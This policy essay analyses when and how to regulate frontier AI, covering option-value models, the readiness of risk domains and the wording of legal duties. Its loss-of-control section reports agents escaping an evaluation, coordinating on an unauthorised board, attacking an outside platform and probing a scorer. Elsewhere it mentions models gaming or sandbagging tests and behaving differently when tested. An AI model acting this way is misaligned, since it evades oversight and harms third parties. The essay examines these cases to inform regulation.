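Delay is a commitment when the harm it allows is irreversible, although the argument for waiting assumes that the costly commitment is the rule. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that these two effects work in opposite directions. A power station can't recover the money it spends on filters if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting, but a forest killed by the pollution doesn't come back, which favours acting now.

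In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can pay once to end emissions of a pollutant permanently, and the harm from each unit of the pollutant changes unpredictably over time. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the present value of the harm from continued emissions equals the cost of ending them. With uncertainty, it should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times as high, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. At a discount rate of 4% a year, with no upward trend in the harm and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as high before the government acts.

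The threshold also depends on how long the pollutant lasts. At the same discount rate, it is half as high for a pollutant that never disperses as for one that disperses at 4% a year, so permanence here lowers the threshold by exactly as much as uncertainty raised it. Other models give no general answer either. Pindyck describes work by Charles Kolstad in which uncertainty can lead a government to take either more or less initial action when some of the policy's cost is unrecoverable.

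Both regulating AI now and waiting can do irreversible harm. A bad rule can become entrenched and impose compliance costs that companies can't recover. Waiting can lead to deaths and allow models to spread beyond anyone's control. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, note that an open-source model with abilities similar to GPT-3's appeared about two years after it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, no later rule can get every copy back.

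### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. A regulator has a draft standard for one risk domain and is planning for five years. The right standard would prevent 10 units of harm a year, and a wrong one would prevent 2. The chance that the draft is right is p. After two years everyone will know whether it was right. Replacing a wrong standard that already binds developers would be as bad as 12 units of harm.

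If the regulator binds developers now and never revises the rule, it prevents 50 units of harm if the draft is right and 10 if it is wrong. The average is 10 + 40p, where p is the probability that the draft is right. If the regulator revises a wrong rule after two years, it prevents 4 units in those two years and 30 in the next three. Subtracting 12 units for the revision leaves 22, so the average becomes 22 + 28p.

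The regulator could instead study the problem for two years and then impose the right standard, which would prevent 30 units of harm in the remaining three years. It could also require developers to report to it during those two years. Reporting might prevent some harm by itself, because developers look harder for problems and officials hear of them sooner. If reporting prevents 3 units a year, the total rises to 36.

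| Choice | Value over five years | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind now, never revise | 10 + 40p | 22 | 34 |
| Bind now, revise after two years if wrong | 22 + 28p | 30.4 | 38.8 |
| Study for two years, then bind | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Study with reporting duties, then bind | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Study with reporting is the best choice when the draft rule is probably wrong. If the regulator will revise the rule, binding developers now is better once the probability p that the draft is right exceeds 0.5, the point where 22 + 28p equals 36. Without revision, p must exceed 0.65, where 10 + 40p equals 36. A regulator who can't count on being able to change a rule should therefore be more confident in it before adopting it.

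In the example, option value is the benefit of learning during the two years of study. A regulator that waited but learned nothing would adopt the same uncertain draft, and the last three years would be worth 6 + 24p. Learning raises this to 30, a gain of 24(1 − p). But waiting gives up the protection the draft would have provided in the first two years, which is worth 4 + 16p. At p = 0.3, the gain is 16.8 and the loss is 8.8, so even study without reporting is better than a rule that nobody can revise. At p = 0.6, the gain is 9.6 and the loss is 13.6, so the rule is better.

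The break-even point against study with reporting depends heavily on the cost of switching. If that cost is s instead of 12, the break-even point is (2 + s)/(16 + s). If s were 0, binding now would be better whenever p was above 0.125. The break-even point rises to 0.5 when s is 12 and to 0.65 when s is 24. At 24 the regulator gains nothing by revising, because the right standard would prevent only 8 more units in each of the three remaining years. Above 24, the regulator would keep the wrong standard even though everyone knew of a better one, which is lock-in. Lowering the cost of switching therefore strengthens the case for adopting a rule early.

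Reporting matters nearly as much. Without it, a binding rule that can be revised is better than further study whenever p exceeds about 0.29. Reporting duties raise that threshold to 0.5, so a regulator that wants time to study has good reason to ask for reports first.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that two years of study will find the right standard. If the study might fail, and a regulator that has already imposed a binding rule also needs that standard to correct it, then at p = 0.3 study with reporting is the better choice only if the chance of finding the standard is above one in three. If nobody ever found it, study would yield 19.2 and the binding rule 22. Delay is worth little unless current research is likely to settle the question and the study ends on time.

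A regulator may also fail to revise a rule it knows is wrong. At p = 0.6, a binding rule now is still better than study with reporting if the chance of revision is above about 42%.

The right standard can also change. Suppose the technology has changed so much by the fifth year that even the standard that was right in year two prevents only 2 units. Study with reporting then prevents 8 fewer units, for a total of 28, and binding with revision also prevents 8 fewer, so the break-even point stays at 0.5. Technological change isn't a reason to wait if it will continue after the study ends. It would be a reason if the technology were about to settle down, or if regulators could learn to recognise which changes will last.

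Severe but unlikely harms change the result more. Suppose the right standard also lowers by one percentage point the yearly chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm, while reporting and wrong standards have no effect on that chance. That adds 10 units of expected benefit for each year the right standard is in force. The break-even point between study with reporting and binding with revision falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If the disaster were large enough, even a standard that is probably wrong would be worth adopting, provided it did no harm of its own. But the result now depends almost entirely on the one-point reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. Expected benefit may also be the wrong measure when the worst outcome would leave nobody able to revise the standard.

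Estimates of p are also open to bias. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that fisheries suffer because political pressure leads officials to resolve every uncertainty in favour of more fishing. Similarly, companies that oppose a rule benefit from a low estimate of p, while the designers of a test benefit from a high one.

### The dispute over acting early

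The published positions on frontier AI differ partly over how good the available standards are, and partly over how easily governments could correct them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers flexible commitments to prescriptive rules. It welcomes September's White House accord, under which companies promise internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Companies can adapt their controls as models change and choose auditors who need no government licence. Cato thinks the Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish a company that breaks its public promises.

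In the example, this amounts to a low cost of switching. If changing a voluntary commitment costs nothing and every developer keeps its word, the value is 34 + 16p. At p = 0.6 that is 43.6, which is better than any compulsory option. But to match a binding rule with revision at that probability, the commitments would have to deliver about 89% of the protection that full compliance would give. At p = 0.3, they would have to deliver about 93% to match study with reporting.

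Cato's criticisms of the accord make such high figures doubtful. A new developer that never signed may have no obligations under it, and the document doesn't establish who decides whether controls are "robust" or what happens to a company whose controls are not. Cato is also concerned that this vagueness gives the executive wide freedom to punish companies with little justification, a drawback of flexibility that is missing from the example.

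In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. He wrote in July 2025, just after the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. His main evidence is the EU's AI Act, whose drafters first targeted particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, and then had to adjust again when reasoning models appeared. Leicht doubts that regulators can predict such changes. Investment in chips reveals little about the next method because the same chips have many uses, and effects on jobs or safety may appear only after an abrupt jump in ability.

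Leicht is also sceptical of laws that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of capability. A vague condition would leave companies uncertain, while a precise one would encourage developers to train models for the test or make them underperform on it. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. But he opposes a moratorium and supports immediate duties such as reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, partly because they would help governments see where the technology is going.

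Leicht's position is close to study with reporting, and the example supports it when p is below 0.5 and study is likely to succeed. He gives good reasons for a low p, at least for a comprehensive law. If such a law depended on five independent standards, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be 33%. If the regulator could adopt each standard separately, each would be above the break-even point. His argument is weaker on what waiting would achieve. He admits that he has no reliable way to tell when a technical approach will last, and without one the regulator could finish the study period knowing no more than before.

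Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, share part of this concern. They warn that premature government action "could risk ossification", and they would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities. But they think self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. They recommend that governments support the development of standards, create ways to enforce them, and require developers to disclose information. The standards would be updated regularly based on technical evidence. In their later article, Anderljung and Korinek list developments that could justify changing the rules. For example, if AI proves less risky than expected, governments might reduce the burden on developers.

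This approach combines study with reporting, and a binding rule with revision. In the example, it does well at both values of p if the regulator moves from study to a binding rule at the right time. It also depends heavily on the updates being made. Without them, the break-even point is 0.65, and the warning about ossification applies to the paper's own standards.

Anderljung and Korinek also point out a weakness in relying on reports. Under President Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department could have learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but it was unclear whether anyone in government had the power to intervene. If no one did, reports would be worth much less than the assumed 3 units a year.

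A coalition of twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked for that power in a letter to the Senate dated September 16, 2026, which ARI published. They want the government to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. They argue that incidents in the summer of 2026, in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, show that transparency and voluntary promises are not enough.

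If the letter means that every standard should bind at once, the example supports that only where p is above 0.5, or above 0.65 if nobody will revise the rules. The letter doesn't discuss revision. But its signatories have a strong reply, because they believe advanced AI poses catastrophic and possibly existential risks. On that view, the calculation should include the disaster term, and with the figures above, a 30% chance of being right would be enough. Someone who thinks such a disaster far less likely will still get a break-even point near 0.5, and more detail about the ordinary costs of regulation won't settle that disagreement.

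The letter can also support a less hurried approach, because it asks Congress to empower the government to set binding standards but sets no deadlines for individual standards. Congress could grant that authority now and let an agency use it in one domain while studying another. The agency would then be free to act on what it learned, which is Fisher's condition for information to have value. The letter does not specify which domains should come first.

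## Judging which risk domains are ready for binding rules

The published proposals choose risk domains on different grounds. ARI considered which tests developers can already run when it drew up its list. Anthropic picked domains where it thinks harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. A domain can meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still have no usable test, in which case a binding safety standard would be little better than a guess.

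### Five questions about readiness

A legislator can ask the same five questions about each domain:

1. Do experts agree on how the harm happens? If they don't, a drafter can't tell which step a rule should block.
2. Would two competent teams testing the same model get about the same result?
3. Does any safeguard work? Without one, the only response to a bad test result is to withhold the model.
4. Are there enough qualified testers outside the companies?
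5. Will the test stay useful for longer than the regulator takes to review it?

The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of safety-framework requirements gives an idea of how long a test written into a binding rule must stay valid. Each review also needs time for drafting and public comment, so the test has to last well over a year. Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary need review the coverage thresholds only every two years, and a new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

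How good the answers must be depends on the rule. A duty to run the best available test and report the result can work with weak answers to most of the questions. A rule that forbids release above a given score needs good answers to all five, because release then depends on that score alone.

No domain is ready for binding rules if the criteria are applied strictly. Khan argues that even cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. But some domains are much further from ready than others.

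### Offensive cyber operations

Security engineers have decades of records of how attackers enter a network, move through it and steal from it. A model that attacks a network has to take the same steps, so experts largely agree on how the harm happens.

Some cyber tests also have a clear pass or fail result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, uses a simulated attack with 32 steps. A model first completed all 32 in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a model completed all 32 in 6 of 10.

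Ten attempts are too few for a legal threshold. If the true success rate had been 45% in both months, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. Suppose a rule covered any model that completed the attack in at least half its attempts. With ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would be wrongly covered about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would be missed about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, the first error would almost disappear and the second would fall to about 2%. A regulator can solve this problem by paying for more attempts.

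The test's short useful life is harder to fix. No model had completed the attack before April, but by May one was succeeding in more than half of its attempts. A threshold based on this test would soon stop distinguishing the most dangerous models from the rest. Models have also reached company thresholds quickly. On September 1, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its safety framework, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High". If a rule had been written around the High level in February, a more dangerous class of model would have arrived before the rule's first yearly review. OpenAI also defines these levels and decides for itself when a model has reached one.

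The main safeguard is to control who gets the full capability and when. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This gives defenders time to fix software, because someone who can find a flaw can often help repair it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The defenders' head start lasts only until a rival releases an equally capable model or someone steals the model's weights.

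The evidence supports a binding duty to test cyber capabilities before release and to restrict access when the results are bad, but not writing a score from any current test into statute.

### Biological weapons

The steps in a biological attack are also well understood. Someone has to choose an agent, obtain materials, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it. Researchers know far less about how much a model helps with the laboratory work, where good written instructions may not be enough.

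The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the models. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

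The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results appeared. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model. Written tests of biological knowledge are much faster to run, but they can't show whether a novice who gets good answers from a model will succeed in the lab.

A rule for this domain therefore has to specify whether safeguards are required when the evidence is inconclusive. A rule that requires safeguards only after a trial has shown that a model helps would exempt the models in the Hong trial, while one that requires them until a trial has ruled out a doubling of the success rate would cover the same models. If the legislator doesn't specify this, whoever interprets the results will decide whether safeguards are required.

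Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Another developer might conclude from the same results that it had.

The division between known and novel weapons is still useful for phasing in rules. Testers can compare a model's advice about a known pathogen with published methods, but they have no reference answer for a weapon that nobody has made. A regulator could introduce binding rules for known weapons first and continue studying novel ones.

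Biology has an advantage over most other domains because several defences don't depend on the model. Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for early signs of an outbreak and stockpiling protective equipment. These would also help against an unregulated model, although Anthropic warns that they take years to build.

Qualified testers are scarce, partly because the relevant knowledge is sensitive. Khan notes that the US government has classified intelligence, CBRN expertise and secure computing, but no usable way to share them across agencies to evaluate models. A law could require evaluations long before threat specialists have clearance to work with AI experts.

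### Loss of control

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to obtain the answers.

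People can reasonably disagree about what this incident shows. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue "advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One reading is that the company told its models to hack and failed to contain them, which is a serious but familiar kind of engineering failure. Another is that hundreds of agents coordinated without permission and attacked a target outside the test to do better in it. Both readings call for stronger containment, but the second also calls for a way to tell whether a model is inclined to act this way.

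The legislative proposals disagree as well, as becomes clear from applying each one's definition to the July breach:

- The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anybody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, although the bill's list of definitions doesn't explain what loss of control means.
- Anthropic would count a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, and the breach is not known to have hurt anyone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a hacking test was designed to elicit a secret message board.
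- Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. As Broadband Breakfast points out, this breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which MeriTalk reported in October, specifically names autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments.

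So the best-documented incident of the year might be reportable under two of the four but not the other two, which is good evidence that the domain has no agreed account of the harm.

Loss of control has no agreed measure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A count like this can rise because models have become harder to control, because companies run more agents, or because people have started looking for such incidents. To tell these causes apart, a regulator would need to know how many agents ran, for how long and under what controls. Laboratory tests can also mislead, since a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

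Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. She also said it is getting harder to understand why the models act as they do. If she is right, waiting may not make a good test easier to find.

One part of the domain is nevertheless ready for binding rules. Engineers know how to separate a test environment from the internet, limit the credentials an agent holds and log what it sends. An examiner can check these controls without knowing why a model might escape. A rule could require them now, and the July breach suggests that companies don't always apply them well. A rule limiting a model's tendency to evade control would require a way to measure that tendency, which nobody yet has.

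### Automated AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outside body publishes a comparable series. Without a common definition, a regulator can't compare Anthropic's figure with one from OpenAI or Google.

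Even a reliable percentage would need careful interpretation. A model could lead a quarter of the projects while people did all the work that mattered, or it could lead only a tenth and make the decisions that sped up the rest. Legislators worry about the effect on the pace of progress, which a company's share of AI-led work measures only indirectly.

OpenAI's blueprint refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan observes that there is no accepted way to measure it and that the blueprint asks CAISI to develop one with the firms it would measure. She concludes that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until somebody defines that thing. That is a little too strong, because a law can require firms to report specific facts, such as the computing power that AI-run experiments use, before anybody agrees on how to combine those facts into a measure.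 But her conclusion does hold for a legal limit on self-improvement itself.

The account of the harm is also incomplete. Automated research doesn't injure anyone directly, but Anthropic includes it because it could accelerate or amplify the biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. This makes sense, but a regulator still has to decide how much acceleration is too much, without a direct harm such as a disease or a break-in on which to base that decision.

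Several possible safeguards appeared in the last weeks of 2026:

- A House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly. It shares a name with Senator Warner's bill but comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.
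- California's November recommendations would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested on November 30 that a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to build a more advanced one, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

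Nobody has tried any of these as law. The waiting period is the easiest to enforce because it needs a date and a record of what the model did, not a measure of self-improvement. Somebody would still have to decide which models are powerful enough to wait, and whether 60 days is enough to find a serious problem. A cap on capability growth would depend on a capability scale, and such scales have the weaknesses that Ho and colleagues acknowledge in theirs.

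For now, this domain supports compulsory reporting but not much more that relies on measurement.

### Manipulation

Persuasion is easy to test. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Many social scientists already know how to run this kind of comparison, and they could repeat it on a new model in far less time than a laboratory trial in biology takes.

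Manipulation might be the domain most ready for binding rules if judged only by its test, but how a model could go from persuading someone to donate to charity to causing serious public harm is poorly understood. An influence operation has to reach many people and compete with everything else they hear. Experts don't agree on how much one highly persuasive system would change an election, let alone on when it would become dangerous.

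Safeguards are difficult for a similar reason. A developer can have its model refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen and lose few legitimate customers, but advertisers, charities and political campaigns often ask for help with persuasion. ARI's domain covers "harmful manipulation", including large-scale influence operations, particularly those directed by foreign states. The harm depends on who is using the model and whether they are honest about it, and a persuasion score measures neither. In the United States, a broad rule would also face strong constitutional protection for political speech.

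Comparing models with human experts is also useful only for a short time. Once models outperform the experts, the comparison does little to help a regulator distinguish between models.

### The domains compared

The table gives a judgement on each question and the kind of binding duty that the present evidence would support.

| Domain | Agreed account of harm | Repeatable test | Working safeguard | Testers outside companies | Test outlasts a review | Duty ready to bind |
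|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | Yes, with enough attempts | Partly | Some | No | Test before release and restrict access |
| Biology, known agents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Few | Unclear | Safeguards unless tests rule out serious help |
| Biology, novel agents | Partly | No | Partly | Few | Unclear | Assess and report |
| Loss of control | No | No | Containment only | Few | No test yet | Secure test environments |
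| Automated AI research | Partly | No | Untried | Hardly any | No test yet | Report specified facts |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | Many | No | Publish test results |

Adding up the favourable answers would be misleading, because an account of the harm and a safeguard matter most. Manipulation does as well as cyber on testing and better on the supply of testers, but a safety standard can't do much without those two. A government can't buy agreement about how a harm happens the way it can buy more testers and more attempts.

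The supply of testers is the weakest point across most of the table. Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Hashim and colleagues explain that, among the new bills, the House SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verifiers. Under either approach, a cyber rule and a biology rule would need different specialists, and one group could be available well before the other.

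### Which domains the proposals cover

The main proposals mostly agree on cyber and biological risks, and disagree about the domains where measurement is weakest.

| Instrument | Biological and related weapons | Cyber | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
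| ARI's blueprint | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive | Yes | Yes, with misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes, with misalignment | Yes | No |
| Cantwell's framework | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes, including escapes from tests | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes, as evading control | No | No |

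Only the executive order comes close to ranking domains by readiness, because it starts with the one domain where governments already have good tests. But it is voluntary, so it isn't an example of a binding first phase.

ARI says it chose domains by what developers can already test, which makes it hard to explain why its list includes automated AI research and loss of control. Developers do run tests in both, but running a test is a lower standard than having one that another team could repeat and a court could rely on.

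The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by outcome, with the same casualty and damage figures as the New York and Illinois laws. The harm must come from a single incident involving one of the listed routes: help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Automated AI research is not on the list, so a company could automate all its research without creating a catastrophic risk under the bill, unless the resulting model met the definition through one of the listed routes.

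The bill also applies one standard to every domain. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that verifiers would assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In cyber, a verifier could at least begin with test results. For loss of control, it would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure and compare it with the expected benefits of the whole model. A generous verifier and a strict one could reach opposite conclusions without either making an identifiable mistake. The bill does allow panels of experts on specific catastrophic risks to advise on verifiers' licences, and those panels could be a starting point for treating domains separately.

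### Whether the worst risks would come last

Ordering domains by readiness could delay rules for the most serious harms. Regulators understand a harm best when it resembles something that has happened before, and the worst consequences of advanced AI may have no precedent. Loss of control and automated AI research do badly on the readiness questions, yet many people expect the most serious harm from them. Regulators who waited for good tests could spend years improving cyber rules while companies built systems that nobody could control.

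The problem could also reinforce itself. Once a cyber rule is binding, companies hire cyber testers and pay for better cyber tests to comply. A domain without a rule attracts less of that money, so it falls further behind and looks less ready at each review.

The critics can point to the summer's incidents, and the coalition letter that ARI (2026) published also cites several whistleblowers' accounts. Representative Casar wants more than a slower pace. He responded to Amodei's proposals by saying that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams.

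A legislator can use readiness to decide which binding standards come first, and severity to decide where reporting duties and measurement money go first. The two orders can differ. Suppose cyberattacks would do 10 units of harm a year and loss of control 100. With today's tests, a cyber standard would prevent half the harm from cyberattacks, while a loss-of-control standard would prevent only 2% of the harm from loss of control. The cyber standard would then prevent 5 units and the other 2, so a regulator able to write only one should start with cyber. But if research could make either standard ten percentage points more effective, it would prevent 1 more unit of harm from cyberattacks or 10 more from loss of control, so the research money should go to loss of control.

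This answer is correct but incomplete, as the same example shows. The loss-of-control standard needs to prevent only 5% of the harm to match the cyber standard, and a crude rule might do that. If the harm were 1,000 units, the standard would need to prevent only 0.5%. The argument for insisting on a good test first therefore weakens as the harm becomes more severe.

A legislator who takes severity seriously should therefore look for rules that don't need the missing test. Such rules could require secure test environments or a fixed waiting period before a new model is used to help build its successor. An emergency power to halt a model can also start early. Hashim and colleagues say the House SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary this power almost immediately but delay most of its other measures by 18 months, which they consider far too long.

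An outright ban on AI that is too powerful to control requires officials to know when a system has become too powerful, which no present test can establish. A pause on all advanced development avoids this problem because it stops everything above a simple line, such as a compute threshold. But it gives up the benefits of AI above that line, and Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build AI first. No readiness test can settle whether a pause is worth these drawbacks, because that depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is.

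The reply also depends on companies reporting honestly. The coalition letter says they have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If so, voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a standard, and a domain with severe risks but no reliable test needs compulsory reporting from the start, with someone able to check the reports. Setting binding rules for cyber first and doing nothing about loss of control does not answer the objection.

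### Harms that cross domains

The July breach was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. If a law had set binding rules for cyberattacks while loss of control was still under study, OpenAI could have argued that the rules covered people who misuse a model to attack others, and that its own escaped agents fell under loss of control. The agency would then have had to classify the incident before it could respond.

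The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this because its definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so nobody has to establish what the model was trying to do. A phased law could do the same in every domain by applying the binding rule whenever an incident includes a kind of harm the law already covers, even if the cause belongs to a domain under study. ARI similarly says that its standards should cover a threat whether it comes from one domain or several.

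Testing is harder to coordinate across domains. Suppose one examiner finds that a model's hacking ability is just below the limit, and another finds only mild signs that it works around its instructions. Each might pass the model, although the two traits together could cause another incident like the one in July. Separate tests miss this because either trait alone is much less dangerous than the combination. At least one test should therefore give an agent a realistic task and check whether it uses one ability to get around a limit on another. This test would need strong containment, since OpenAI's breach began in a test of hacking ability.

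Automated AI research affects the other risk domains by changing how long their tests stay useful. If it speeds up AI progress, a cyber or biology test that would have been useful for two years might be useful for only one. A regulator therefore needs figures on automated research to set review dates in the other domains, even if it never limits the research itself.

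## Writing requirements that do not fix one method

Current evidence can support a duty to test whether AI models can help with known biological agents, but a legislature still has to choose how to word it. A design standard prescribes the method or technology a company must use, while a performance standard prescribes only the result. The choice among these and looser forms determines how much of today's practice becomes law.

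### One duty in four versions

Suppose a legislature wants developers to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could write the duty in any of these ways:

- *Principle.* The developer must use adequate methods to test whether its model gives serious help, and must keep the risk acceptable.
- *Performance standard.* The developer may release the model only if access to it raises novices' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks by less than five percentage points.
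- *Duty to follow a published framework.* The developer must publish how it tests for this risk and what it will do in response to each result, and then do it.
- *Design standard.* The developer must run the 2026 edition of a named written test with listed prompts. It must also train the model to refuse dangerous requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer the model.

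The first version adapts the most abstract wording considered in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). It is hard to enforce, because a regulator who thinks a company's testing is inadequate has to prove it case by case, and the company knows its own model better. Companies may also do more or less than the law requires, depending on how cautious they are. But the text rarely needs amending, because people's view of what is adequate can change as tests improve.

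The performance standard works as a compromise only if somebody can measure the result. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not rule out a benefit of up to about 6 points, so a developer could not have used it to show compliance with a 5-point limit. By the standard formula, if a model gave no help at all, a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing compliance with that limit. A limit of 2.5 points would require four times as many.

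A performance standard also needs a test, which someone has to design. Schuett and colleagues cite car crash testing as a case where the law sets a broad objective and leaves the method to manufacturers. The American crash standard leaves the car's structure open but specifies the barrier, the speed and the dummies used in the test. Companies can exploit a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected an emissions test and cut their pollution only while it ran. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test could produce a similar result, even if no engineer intended it.

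An official can check fairly easily whether a developer followed its own framework, so the developer's best way around the duty to follow it is to promise little or to promise vaguely. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Observers could reasonably disagree about whether a given model had reached that level, and the developer would be the first to decide.

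The design standard is the easiest to enforce, because an examiner only has to check the edition of the test and the training records, but it also becomes outdated fastest. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues already cited research suggesting that developers might do better to change how a model internally represents harmful behaviour than to rely on RLHF. Under the fourth version, a developer that adopted the better method would still have to use RLHF.

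| Version | Enforcing it | Gaming it | Updating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Costly, since officials must judge each case | Choose a lenient reading of "adequate" | Little need to change the text |
| Performance standard | Simple once a valid measurement exists | Do well only under test conditions | Revise the limit or the test |
| Published framework | Simple for broken promises, impossible for weak ones | Promise little | The developer does it, in either direction |
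| Design standard | Simple | Train for the named test | Amend the rule each time methods change |

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting near the top of that table and moving down. Legislators would first require developers to follow broad safety principles, while regulators and independent outsiders closely watched how they did so. As good practice became clear and regulators gained expertise, more of the requirements would become specific rules.

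The order rests on the claim that developers know more than officials. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and have full access to their own models, but they also have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety. Schuett and colleagues think officials can judge a company's method more easily than they could invent one. A principle makes the developer responsible for finding a good method, and close oversight is supposed to stop the developer from choosing one that is merely convenient.

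To decide where each detail belongs, the paper asks two sets of questions. The first limits how specific a requirement should be at all:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How far do the companies' incentives match the aim of the rule?

The second set concerns how to divide the detail among the legislature, the regulator and the bodies that write voluntary standards. It covers who has the expertise and information, how often the detail will change and how hard it is for each body to change it, whose incentives fit the public interest, and whether the higher body can supervise the lower one.

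How specific a requirement should be depends on the duty. Schuett and colleagues think reporting duties can be quite specific now, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to hold information back. Security rules should be moderately specific, because national security agencies understand determined attackers but defences particular to AI are still new. Testing requirements should stay abstract in statutes, regulations and even voluntary standards, largely because of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The best prompts and tools for this vary between models, and a developer's own staff usually know them best.

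For the biological duty, this suggests a statute that requires testing before release and a regulation that lists what the developer must report, such as who ran the tests, how hard they tried to elicit dangerous abilities and what they found. Neither would name a test. A cyber rule could probably be more specific, since cyber tests now give fairly repeatable results. The paper sorts duties by type and barely by risk domain, but its questions work just as well for domains.

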